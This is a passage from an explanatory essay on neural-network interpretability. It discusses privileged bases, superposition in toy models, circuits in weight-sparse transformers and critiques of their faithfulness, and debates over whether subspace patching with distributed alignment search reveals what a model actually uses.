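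The trick fails if the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and the reading becomes 3. If we rotate the layer first, ReLU is applied to (1.41, 0), which it doesn't change because neither number is negative. Rotating back gives (1, −1), and the reading is still 2. The only linear changes to a ReLU layer that the next weights can always undo are reordering the neurons and multiplying a neuron by a positive number, and both keep each neuron on its own axis.

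A layer like this has a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), like some other researchers, usually reserve the word "neuron" for such layers. They think asking whether a coordinate is interpretable makes sense only if something distinguishes it from other directions.

In a transformer, the MLP activations therefore have a privileged basis, but the down-projection mixes them, so the MLP outputs don't have one. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is why circuits of MLP activations were a hundred times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs. The residual stream also has no privileged basis by design, since every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices that could absorb a rotation. The one exception is normalisation, which in its usual form treats the coordinates slightly differently from other directions.

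We should therefore expect learned rotations to help more in the residual stream than in the MLP activations.

### Favoured axes where there should be none

Trained models don't fully fit this argument. Tim Dettmers, a machine-learning researcher, found that a few residual-stream coordinates in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. If features lay in random directions, each would spread over all the coordinates, and extreme values would not keep appearing in the same few.

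In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. They counted any value above 6 or below −6 as an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates had at least one outlier over a batch of about 131,000 tokens.

They also measured kurtosis, which doesn't depend on a cut-off and is high when a few values are much more extreme than the rest. The coordinates of a vector in a random direction follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A vector lying entirely along one of 1,280 axes would have a kurtosis of nearly 1,280. The model's residual stream had a kurtosis far above 3, but after a random rotation the same activations had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3, so the extreme values were specific to the neuron axes.

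Elhage and colleagues tested three explanations:

- **Normalisation.** They trained a model with a version of the normalisation step that treats all directions alike. It performed just as well, and its extreme values were, if anything, more pronounced.
- **Rounding errors.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which could make it useful to keep large and small quantities in separate coordinates. But when the researchers rotated the trained model's residual stream and adjusted every matrix to match, the change in its loss was tiny, smaller than the differences between training runs with different random seeds.
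- **Training.** They trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the blocks. One used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different rotation for every read and write. Both learned as well as the original, and both had a residual kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the model with a single rotation, the extreme values reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks used for their computation. In the other model, where the blocks had no coordinates in common, they nearly vanished.

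These results led them to suspect Adam, the algorithm most researchers use to adjust the weights. Adam divides each weight's step by the size of that weight's recent gradients, so its steps depend on the choice of axes. Suppose the gradient for two weights is (4, 0) and the step size is 0.01. Adam's first step has a length of 0.01. If we rotate the problem by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes (2.83, 2.83), which is just as long, but Adam now moves both weights by 0.01, a step of length 0.014. Plain gradient descent would take steps of equal length in both cases.

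Elhage and colleagues called this conclusion provisional because they had reached it by elimination. Caples and Neuhaus then tested it directly in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They reproduced the outliers in a model trained on simple stories, with 12 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The favoured axes disappeared when they replaced Adam with stochastic gradient descent.

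However, a favoured axis in the residual stream may not be meaningful. Kurtosis measures how unevenly a vector's size is spread over its coordinates, and neither study shows that the outlier coordinates carry recognisable concepts. The models with random rotations learned just as well without favoured residual axes, so these axes look more like a side effect of training than something necessary for the computation. They are a good reason to check residual coordinates, but only weak evidence that each one holds a single variable.

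### Why features still share neurons

Even where the architecture does favour the neuron axes, a network may have more features to store than it has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this problem in networks small enough to examine completely. They generated inputs whose true features they knew, which nobody can do for a real language model. Each feature is 0 with a fixed probability, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses n features into a smaller number m of hidden values and then tries to reconstruct them:

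hidden = W × features
reconstruction = ReLU(Wᵀ × hidden + b),

where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped and b is a set of constants. The loss is the squared error, with a weight for the importance of each feature.

A network with two features to represent and only one hidden value can store the first feature and ignore the second, or store both in opposite directions, so that the hidden value is the first feature minus the second. With both stored, if only the first is active, at 0.8, the hidden value is 0.8 and the reconstruction is (0.8, 0). If only the second is active, at 0.6, the hidden value is −0.6 and the reconstruction is (0, 0.6). Both reconstructions are exact. But if both features are active at these values, the hidden value is 0.2 and the reconstruction is (0.2, 0), far from the correct (0.8, 0.6).

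Sharing therefore causes error only when both features are active. The table gives the expected squared error for two equally important, independent features. In the middle column, the network always outputs the average value of the feature it doesn't store.

| How often each feature is active | Store one, ignore the other | Store both in opposite directions |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.083 | 0.333 |
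| Half of the time | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| One time in ten | 0.031 | 0.003 |

The trained networks behaved as this arithmetic suggests. When the features were always active, a network with five hidden values stored the five most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones. A purely linear network never did this because it has no final ReLU to filter out the interference.

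The hidden values in these networks don't pass through a nonlinearity, so we can rotate them freely, and there is no reason for a feature to lie along an axis. Elhage and colleagues therefore also applied ReLU to the hidden layer. The features then lined up with the neurons, and many neurons carried a single feature. In networks with ten features and five neurons, as sparsity increased, the best solutions changed from neurons with one feature each to neurons with several, though both kinds could exist in the same network.

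That network had little use for its hidden ReLU, since it only had to reproduce its input, and it avoided the ReLU's effect whenever it could. A better test was to compute absolute values, which need the nonlinearity:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

With three features and six neurons, the network learned this solution, using one neuron for the positive side of each feature and one for the negative side. Elhage and colleagues then trained a network with 100 features and only 40 neurons. When the features were always active, each neuron represented a single feature. When they were very sparse, the neurons represented mixtures of features, and the network still computed useful approximations. At intermediate sparsity, some neurons were highly mixed, but many represented a single feature, usually one of the most important.

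In one arrangement they found, a neuron reads feature A with a weight of 2 and feature B with a weight of −0.5, then writes to A's output with a weight of 0.5 and to B's with a weight of 2. If B is −0.8 and A is 0, the neuron's activation is 0.4, so it writes the correct 0.8 to B's output and a small error of 0.2 to A's. If A is 0.8 and B is 0, the activation is 1.6, so it writes the correct 0.8 to A's output but 3.2 to B's, which should be 0. A second neuron corrects this by pushing B's output below zero whenever A is high, so the final ReLU sets it to 0. Patching only the first neuron would disturb both features, and the effect of patching the second can't be understood without knowing about the first.

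Many neurons in the absolute-value network had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. Their strongest activations nearly always came from the main feature, but weaker ones had mixed causes. This could explain why GPT-4's descriptions of GPT-2 neurons scored well on the strongest examples but failed when Huang and colleagues tested them more widely.

So features align with neurons in these networks if the layer has a coordinate-wise nonlinearity that the task requires, and if the features are common enough, or few enough, that sharing neurons would do more harm than good. More important features are also more likely to align. Language seems to be a poor fit for the second condition. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models store facts about people with only a modest public presence, who probably come up less than once in a million tokens. Features like that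 almost never occur together, so storing them in the same neurons causes very little interference.

In the toy networks with a hidden ReLU, a feature typically corresponded to a particular set of neurons rather than an arbitrary direction, even when individual neurons responded to several features. This fits the view that small sets are the right unit for MLP activations. It is uncertain how far the result applies to real networks, since the toy features are mostly independent and the toy networks have at most a few dozen neurons.

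### Training a network to use its neurons

Superposition depends on the training objective, so researchers can try to remove it through training. In the toy networks, adding a penalty on the total size of the hidden activations removed it but raised the loss.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues tried a different constraint on small language models at OpenAI. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few residual coordinates, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many of them.

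This constraint also means the residual stream can no longer be rotated freely. If a neuron reads one coordinate with weights (1, 0), rotating the stream by 45 degrees changes them to (0.71, 0.71), two nonzero weights instead of one. Most rotations would exceed a fixed limit on nonzero weights, so the limit favours the axes in the residual stream as well as in the MLP activations.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, or a probability of about 0.86 for the right answer. They used gradient descent to choose which parts to keep and fixed the rest at their average values. At the same loss, the sparse model's circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well.

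One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes (neurons, attention channels, and places where a block reads or writes a residual coordinate) and 9 connections. One MLP neuron is active on both kinds of opening mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. This circuit closely fits the view that single neurons carry the variables a network uses.

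Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted from this circuit that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is good evidence for the explanation.

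On harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though much less than in dense models. Some nodes with a clear role in one task also responded to other things in the rest of the training data.

Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, but the researchers have not been able to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

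They hope instead to use sparse models to interpret dense ones. In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model together with linear maps, called bridges, between its activations and those of a dense model. In two examples, they changed one coordinate in the sparse model and used a bridge to convert this into a change along a direction in the dense model. In the first, they changed the one residual coordinate that distinguished single from double quotation marks, and the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. The second, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. So even when two networks represent the same variable, the unit that explains it may depend on how each was trained.

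Removing weights after training doesn't seem to have the same effect. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) reports that pruning 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from a trained image model made circuits with about 3 or 9 times fewer weights, but the circuits were no smaller as a share of the weights that remained, and slightly larger at equal accuracy. The comparison is loose, since Gao and colleagues removed far more weights and studied code, but it suggests that sparsity has this effect only if it shapes what the network learns.

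### Do the small circuits describe the whole model?

The search that finds these small circuits rewards small size, so it might be responsible for part of the result. In February 2026, Jacob Drori's *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reported a replication on two-layer models trained on simple stories. He confirmed that the circuits looked interpretable and that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, although the advantage was weaker on one of his three tasks. He then compared the circuits with the complete models and found four kinds of mismatch.

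First, the search could find circuits for behaviour that the model doesn't have. Drori searched for a circuit that continues "when leo went to the woods," with "is", and the same sentence about Rita with "when". About 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy on this meaningless task, compared with about 10 for the sensible version with "he" and "she".

Second, an attention head in one circuit for choosing the pronoun attended evenly to all the words, while the same head in the full model attended mainly to the name. Third, some nodes had different roles in the circuit and the full model. One was negative for female names in the circuit but positive for male names in the full model.

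The fourth mismatch is the most serious for anyone who wants to predict what a model will do. The task was to complete sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences with one male and one female name. On those sentences, a circuit can match the gender of the first name or choose the opposite of the second, and both rules give the right answer. With two male names, the second rule wrongly gives "her". The full model was right 81 per cent of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet many of the 77 searches that reached the target loss produced circuits that were almost always wrong on such sentences.

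Drori traced part of the problem to normalisation. Removing most of the nodes makes the final residual vector shorter, and the normalisation step then scales up what is left. Suppose a node contributes 1 to the right answer in a vector of length 10. If ablation shrinks the vector to length 2, the same contribution counts five times as much. When Drori kept the scaling factors from the full model, the circuits had to be much larger. Using the full model's factors improved the circuits' answers on same-gender sentences in one model but made them worse in another, so it isn't a complete fix.

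Drori also set the excluded nodes to zero because this gave him smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues had set them to their averages. He acknowledges that averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but says that even choosing a pronoun would then have taken about 100 nodes. A commenter on his post praised the evidence that nodes change roles, but reported that averages had generally given smaller circuits than zeros in their own experiments. Nobody has yet shown that the quotation-mark circuit has the faults Drori found, and the successful prediction about long lists is evidence that the bracket circuit does not have them.

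Gao and colleagues had already conceded part of the criticism. They wrote that their circuits were not fully faithful under a stricter test, which replaces each excluded node's value with values it takes on other inputs instead of with a constant. They argued that unnatural states should harm a circuit's performance much more often than help it. The meaningless task shows that such states can help when a search selects which nodes to remove.

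A second reply to Drori's post explains how the search can produce a misleading circuit. Suppose one node raises the logit of "when" by 3 after a female name and another lowers it by 3. In the full model they cancel out. If the search removes only the second, the circuit predicts "when" after every female name. The commenter recommends letting an adversary choose which of the excluded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it works whichever of them are ablated.

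The same commenter suspected that recent work on neurons in ordinary models had this problem too, but hadn't checked. The risk seems smaller for the 200-neuron agreement circuit in Llama, because Arora and colleagues ranked neurons by their estimated effects instead of training a mask to minimise the circuit's loss. But they tested the circuit on sentences from the same four templates they used for ranking, and the circuits that followed the wrong pronoun rule would have passed a test like that.

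Drori said that his results count against the search for circuits, not against weight-sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) supports this distinction with a study of single weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and in Drori's. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights were interpretable on their own, far more than in dense models. Weight-sparse training may therefore make the parts of a network easier to understand, even if researchers have not yet found a reliable way to choose the parts that matter for a task.

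## Does a successful subspace patch show what the model uses?

Distributed alignment search (DAS) adjusts a subspace until patching it changes the output as an algorithm predicts. The search optimizes only for that change, so it may settle on a subspace that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen and called the result an "interpretability illusion". Atticus Geiger, who helped invent DAS, co-authored the paper's conference version, which has the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). He also co-authored a reply that rejected the label.

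### A patch that works through a silent neuron

For a single direction v of length 1, the subspace patch described earlier becomes

patched vector = base + (source reading − base reading) × v.

This can change the output only if the readings differ between the two inputs and later layers respond to v. If the network uses v to carry a variable, both conditions hold. But v can also meet them by combining two directions that the network doesn't use together:

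- A causally disconnected direction never affects the output, whatever value it takes, although it may vary with the input.
- A dormant direction hardly varies over real inputs, so patching it does almost nothing, but it would change the output if it took an unusual value.

Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input x, the neurons have values x, 0 and x, and their output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so the output is always x. Neuron 1 is disconnected because its output weight is 0, and neuron 2 is dormant because its value is always 0. Neuron 3 carries the input to the output.

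With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the layer is (1, 0, 1) for the base and (5, 0, 5) for the source. We patch along (0.71, 0.71, 0), an equal mixture of the first two neurons' axes. The readings are 0.71 and 3.54, so the patch adds 2.83 × (0.71, 0.71, 0) = (2, 2, 0). The layer becomes (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

| What the patch takes from the source | Layer after the patch | Output |
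|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neurons 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction (0.71, 0.71, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching along the mixed direction gives the source's answer for every pair of inputs, just as patching neuron 3 does, so its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) would be perfect. But patching neurons 1 and 2 together has no effect, even though the mixed direction lies in the plane they span. Copying both neurons leaves neuron 2 at 0, its value in both runs. The one-dimensional patch splits neuron 1's difference of 4 between the two neurons, which moves neuron 2 to 2, a value it never takes without the patch.

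A search that maximises the effect will tend towards such equal mixtures. If v makes an angle α with the disconnected direction, the patch moves the dormant direction by cos α × sin α times the difference between the inputs. The factor cos α × sin α reaches its maximum of one half at 45 degrees.

### Why MLP layers are prone to this

In GPT-2 small, each MLP's down-projection maps 3,072 activations to 768 outputs. Its null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, three quarters of the activation space. Directions in this null space are causally disconnected, meaning that changing the activations along them does not affect the MLP's output.

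Information still reaches the null space because an MLP reads the residual stream and, as Makelov and colleagues found, its nonlinearity mostly preserves the differences between inputs. The other ingredient is also available. The down-projection can produce any vector in the residual stream, so for any signal that later layers read, some direction in the MLP activations would write it.

They therefore expect misleading directions in any MLP between a component that writes a signal to the residual stream and another that reads it, even if the MLP has no part in the task. The architecture also favours the neuron axes most in MLP activations, so a search over arbitrary directions is most likely to mislead in the layers where there is the best reason to look at neurons.

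### Finding a name's position in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in a real model, GPT-2 small, using sentences about giving that other researchers had already studied in that model. The correct next word after "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" is "Mary". Four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening sentence. Heads in later layers use this signal to find the other name and copy it. The earlier researchers had found no significant contribution from the layer-8 MLP, which lies between the two groups of heads.

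Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the name's position in the layer-8 MLP activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They patched between pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of "Mary" and "John". A successful patch makes the model choose the repeated name, which is the wrong answer. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a sentence frame that were not in the training data.

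They measured how much of the logit difference between the right and the wrong name each patch removed. At 0 per cent the patch has no effect, and at 100 per cent the two names have equal logits. They also counted how often the patch flipped the answer.

| What the patch replaces | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All layer-8 MLP activations | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
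| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without the part the copying heads ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching along the MLP direction removes almost half of the model's preference for the right name. But patching all the MLP activations, including their component along this direction, makes the preference slightly stronger. Most of the direction's effect also disappears without its null-space part. The direction's two parts have lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture we expect from the toy network.

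The residual direction passes both tests. The residual stream has no null space that all later components share, so Makelov and colleagues instead measured how much of the direction lies in the 192 dimensions that three of the name-copying heads use to compute their attention scores. The learned direction has 91 per cent of its length in those dimensions, compared with about half for a random direction.

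They also had evidence that didn't depend on DAS. They used the gradients of the copying heads' attention to calculate which direction in the residual stream would shift attention most strongly from one name to the other. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the DAS direction (1 would mean the same direction), compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. When they checked which components write to the DAS direction, only the heads already known to signal position wrote different values for the two name orders. This evidence is much stronger than the patch's success alone because it shows where the signal comes from and what uses it.

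Using a larger subspace did not avoid the problem. Patching a 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP removed 62 per cent of the logit difference. Makelov and colleagues then split each of the 100 directions into its null-space part and the rest, and patched the resulting 200-dimensional subspace. Although this subspace contains the original one, the effect fell to 17 per cent. In the residual stream, the same procedure left the effect at about 200 per cent.

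### Could the MLP contain signals that cancel?

The table is also consistent with the MLP containing two subspaces that both carry the name's position but push the answer in opposite directions. Patching the whole layer would then leave the output unchanged because the two effects cancel, while patching only one subspace would change it.

We can describe the toy network this way too. Patching along (0.71, −0.71, 0) gives the layer (3, −2, 1) and an output of −3, a change of −4 that cancels the +4 from the misleading direction. So the plane of neurons 1 and 2 has no effect, and it is equally true that the plane contains two directions with strong but opposite effects.

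Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out for any particular MLP, but they think it unlikely as a general explanation because it would require cancelling signals in practically every MLP between two communicating components. To test whether the MLP's learned weights mattered, they replaced them with random weights that gave outputs of a similar size. They trained DAS on the activations of this random MLP and added the change produced by the patch to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original patch had.

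Random weights can't contain a learned representation of name position. The direction must exist because the MLP receives the residual stream and some combination of its outputs can affect the later heads. A successful patch at this location is therefore weak evidence of what the MLP has learned.

### Changing a fact without finding it

The second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts from eight kinds of relation. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP so that patching it would swap the answers, for example making the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. These patches often worked, but the effect disappeared when the null-space part of the direction was removed. Patching the whole MLP barely changed the difference in logits between the two answers.

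The result bears on editing facts by changing a model's weights. One popular method, ROME, adds a simple correction to the down-projection of a single MLP, which changes the MLP's output when the model processes the chosen subject. Makelov and colleagues proved that for every one-dimensional patch in an MLP, there is a weight edit of this kind that produces the same MLP output at the patched word. They also approximated ROME's edits by intervening on single directions. In layers 20 to 35, these interventions had effects similar to ROME's. Without the null-space parts of the directions, the interventions had almost no effect.

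This helps explain why other researchers had found that such edits succeed even in layers that didn't seem to store the fact. An edit can create a new route from the subject to the chosen answer, so its success is evidence that the layer can influence the answer, but not that the layer stored the original fact.

### The reply from the inventors of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)’s “Interpretability Illusion” Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected to both the test for an illusion and the experiments.

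They applied the null-space test to neuron 3 of the toy network, which both sides agree carries the input. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so only the (0, 0.4, 0.2) part of the neuron's axis (0, 0, 1) affects the output. The remainder, (0, −0.4, 0.8), has no effect because 2 × (−0.4) + 0.8 = 0. Patching the neuron from 1 to 5 gives an output of 5, but patching with only the part that affects the output gives 1.8, so by that standard neuron 3 is also an illusion.

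However, the output is 1.8 only because the vector is shorter than 1. The patch uses the vector twice, once to take the reading and once to add the change, so a short vector weakens the patch. Rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1 returns the output to 5. Wu and colleagues wrote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but in this network rescaling removes it. The misleading direction also gives 5 with rescaling, compared with 2.6 without it.

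The test therefore rejects both directions or accepts both, depending on the scaling, so it can't distinguish the working neuron from the misleading mixture. This is partly because the toy network has only one output, so its output weights can respond to only one direction, whereas GPT-2's down-projection can respond to 768. According to Wu and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vectors, so the fall from 46.7 to 13.5 per cent isn't caused by a short vector.

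Wu and colleagues' broader point still holds despite the problem with their example. A layer's activations vary with the input, and training does not force this variation to stay out of the null space. A direction that carries a variable may well have a part that later layers ignore, and a neuron's axis may have one too. Finding such a part is not enough to dismiss a patch, whether it copies a neuron or a learned direction.

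They also point out that the toy network has more than one correct description. If we rotate its hidden layer so that the misleading direction becomes one of the axes, that axis holds a multiple of the input and passes it to the output. Makelov and colleagues had described a similar rotation and agreed that their labels were artificial in this network. But they argue that in real models, an equivalent change of description would have to mix the MLP activations with the residual stream, and they have reasons to treat these as separate components.

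### What counts as a successful patch?

Wu and colleagues' strongest criticism on the name task is that the MLP direction hardly changed any answers. Its IIA was 4.2 per cent, while GPT-2 gets the ordinary task right about 92 per cent of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything relevant, and argue that DAS gave no false result because researchers would have rejected the direction based on its usual measure.

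They add that the logit measure can exaggerate an effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, it removes about half of the logit difference but barely affects the model's answer. The sentences in this task typically had a much larger logit difference, about 3.3 on average. Removing 46.7 per cent of that would lower the odds in favour of the right name from about 27:1 to about 6:1, a considerable change even though the model would still give the right answer.

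Makelov and colleagues defend the logit measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to a signal, so patching only one may not flip the answer. Results in the reply by Wu and colleagues support this argument. When they trained DAS separately on each attention head in layer 8, every head had an IIA of about 0, including the two that earlier work had identified as carrying the name's position. Those two heads together still scored below 20 per cent. An IIA near 0 can't show that a component is irrelevant if known parts of the circuit get the same score.

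The two groups agree on what happened in GPT-2. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and found an IIA of about 70 per cent for the residual stream after layer 8, but only 4 per cent for the MLP activations. The IIA was 48 per cent at the attention output, which is consistent with attention heads supplying the signal, and 0 at the MLP's input and output in every layer.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiment is harder to answer. Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the only prediction was that the model would give the source's answer. Pîslar and colleagues found the same weakness in their test of the total of three numbers. Wu and colleagues suspected that such a direction wouldn't work for other facts. In the 2024 version of their paper, Makelov and colleagues acknowledged that the effect seemed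 strongest when DAS overfitted a small dataset.

The factual experiment is therefore weak evidence against a DAS study with many examples and separate test data. It still matters for editing methods such as ROME, which change one fact at a time, because a successful edit can likewise be mistaken for proof of where the fact was stored.

Makelov and colleagues have therefore shown that a patch can have a substantial effect, even on new sentences, through a route that the model barely uses, but they haven't shown that DAS normally gives such routes high IIA when researchers train and test it properly. Wu and colleagues have shown that finding a null-space part can't settle whether the model uses the patched subspace. Their low scores in the MLP don't explain away the substantial change in logits there.

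### What DAS finds in untrained networks

The experiment with random MLP weights changed one component of an otherwise trained model. A stricter control leaves the whole network untrained. Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on such networks in their original work and found that it didn't raise IIA when the hidden layers were small, but did when they were very wide.

The search has more freedom in a wider layer, because a rotation of 1,000 neurons has almost 500,000 adjustable angles, while a rotation of 16 neurons has 120. A wide layer with random weights also contains many different nonlinear mixtures of the inputs. Some combination of these may happen to track a variable such as "the first two objects are equal", and the random weights that follow may happen to respond to it. The search would then find something that is present in the activations but that the network didn't learn in order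 to solve a task.

This control supports the result for the smallest equality network. The concern that the search could fit anything is greater for large language models, whose residual streams have thousands of coordinates. The random rotation in the Alpaca experiment is a weaker control because nobody optimised it. It shows how well an arbitrary subspace does, but not how well the search would do in a model that had learned nothing. Two of the four algorithms failed to reach Alpaca's accuracy, which is better evidence that the search couldn't fit every algorithm.

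### If the map need not be linear

DAS can only rotate a layer's activations, so it misses any variable that no linear subspace can isolate. Replacing the rotation with a more flexible function could fix this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) investigated what happens when this function, which they call an alignment map, can be any invertible function. The patching procedure stays the same, except that the map and its inverse replace the rotation and its inverse.

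They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm in this way. The assumptions include that different inputs produce different hidden activations, and that some setting of those activations can produce each possible output. Their definition also assumes that the network and the algorithm give the same answers on ordinary inputs.

The earlier addition example, in which 17 + 25 should give 32 once its carry comes from 30 + 47, illustrates why this is possible. Every sum has its own activation vector, so an unrestricted map can convert that vector into two coordinates, one for the carry and one for everything else about the sum. Replacing the carry coordinate of 17 + 25 then gives a combination that no real sum has. The inverse map can send this combination to an activation vector that later layers turn into 32.

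The map can make the same kind of choice for every pair of sums. All the patches will then succeed because the map performs the computation that the researcher wanted to attribute to the network. This holds whether the network computes a carry, looks up the answer in some other way, or uses a method nobody has thought of.

Sutter and colleagues also found this problem in practice. In the equality task, Geiger and colleagues' rotations had worked much better in the first layer than in later ones, but that difference disappeared with more powerful maps. Some nonlinear maps exceeded 80 per cent IIA even in randomly initialised networks.

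On the name task, they found maps that reached 100 per cent IIA in randomly initialised models from Pythia, a family of language models. They also found alignments for the smallest trained Pythia models, which couldn't do the task. A perfect score can't explain how a model identifies the right name if the model can't identify it.

Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became sufficient for a perfect score as training progressed, which suggests that the flexibility of the map may itself be informative. A simple map that works only after training is better evidence of something the model has learned than a complicated map that works just as well before training. But they see no principled way to decide how much added complexity a gain in accuracy justifies.

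Their theorem doesn't apply to ordinary DAS, because the proof depends on maps more flexible than a rotation. But the theorem does show that causal success alone doesn't justify trusting linear maps. We also need a reason to believe that the network encodes the variable linearly.

Restricting the map to single neurons is an even stronger assumption. It makes the search less likely to find a false alignment but more likely to miss a real one. A small set of neurons that works on new inputs is therefore strong evidence that the alignment is real, while the failure of all such sets is weak evidence that the variable is absent.

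In August 2025, Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard argued in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that the most productive way to approach the question of which maps should count is through generalisation and prediction. A map that merely stores a suitable activation vector for each pair of sums could score perfectly on the examples used to fit it, but it would do badly by this standard because it offers no prediction for a new pair. A map would do well if it was learned from some sums and correctly predicted the effects of patches on others. The standard doesn't require the map to be linear.

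### Activations outside their normal range

The inverse map in the addition example succeeds by using activation vectors that no real sum produces. The misleading patch in the three-neuron network also creates an unusual state by moving neuron 2 from 0 to 2. Grant and colleagues had warned that patches of all kinds can create unusual states, which could be a reason to reject any patch that takes the activations outside their normal range.

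That rule would be too strict. The toy network's natural states all have the form (x, 0, x), and patching neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which doesn't have that form either. Its distance from the nearest natural state is 2.83, compared with 2.45 for the result of the misleading patch, (3, 2, 1), so judging by distance alone would favour the wrong patch.

An unusual state is a problem only if its unusual part produces the effect. In (1, 0, 5), neurons 1 and 3 hold values that never occur together, but the output doesn't depend on neuron 1, so the mismatch is harmless. In (3, 2, 1), neuron 2's unusual value contributes 4 of the output's 5. Grant and colleagues draw this distinction between harmless and harmful departures.

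Makelov and colleagues saw a harmful departure in GPT-2. Without a patch, the layer-8 MLP's output along the direction that the copying heads use differed only slightly between the two name orders. After the patch, the difference was large and had the opposite sign. The patch made the MLP send the later heads a signal that it barely sends on ordinary sentences.

Grant and colleagues propose reducing such departures by adding a penalty to the search that keeps patched activations close to natural activations in which the variables have the intended values. This should make the search less likely to use silent routes, but the distances in the toy network suggest that researchers still need to check which part of a patch causes its effect.

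### Checks that make a result more convincing

No single check can prove that a model uses a subspace, but several of them can expose a misleading one at little cost:

1. Patch the whole component as well as the subspace. If the subspace has a strong effect and the whole component has none, the explanation has to account for the difference. Cancelling signals are a possible reason, so this is grounds for further tests, not automatic rejection.
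2. Remove the part that later weights can't read, rescale the remaining direction to length 1 and patch again. This is straightforward for MLP activations because the down-projection defines the null space. In the residual stream, the result depends on which later components the researcher includes.
3. Test on inputs that differ from the training data in more than their order. When Makelov and colleagues trained DAS on sentences with only two names, the effect was much larger on the training sentences than on a test set with other names and sentence frames. Keeping some names, objects and sentence frames for the test makes this kind of overfitting visible.
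4. Run the same search on an untrained network of the same size, with the same amount of training data and the same kind of map. Random weights in just one component can show whether that component's learning matters. If the untrained version does equally well, the score isn't evidence of a learned mechanism.
5. Report how often the answer changes as well as how far the logits move. A component may contribute to a signal without controlling the answer, and a large percentage change in logits may be trivial if the original difference was small.
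6. Search the residual stream before searching an MLP. At a given word, everything that earlier layers contribute to later ones passes through the residual stream, so no earlier component can send the signal around the patch. Makelov and colleagues recommend these bottlenecks for that reason.
7. Find out which components write to the subspace on ordinary inputs and which ones read from it. For the name's position in GPT-2, the known signalling heads wrote to the residual direction and the known copying heads read it. A direction that succeeds only under a patch will usually lack a component that normally writes to it.

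## Neurons, subspaces and learned features on the same language tasks

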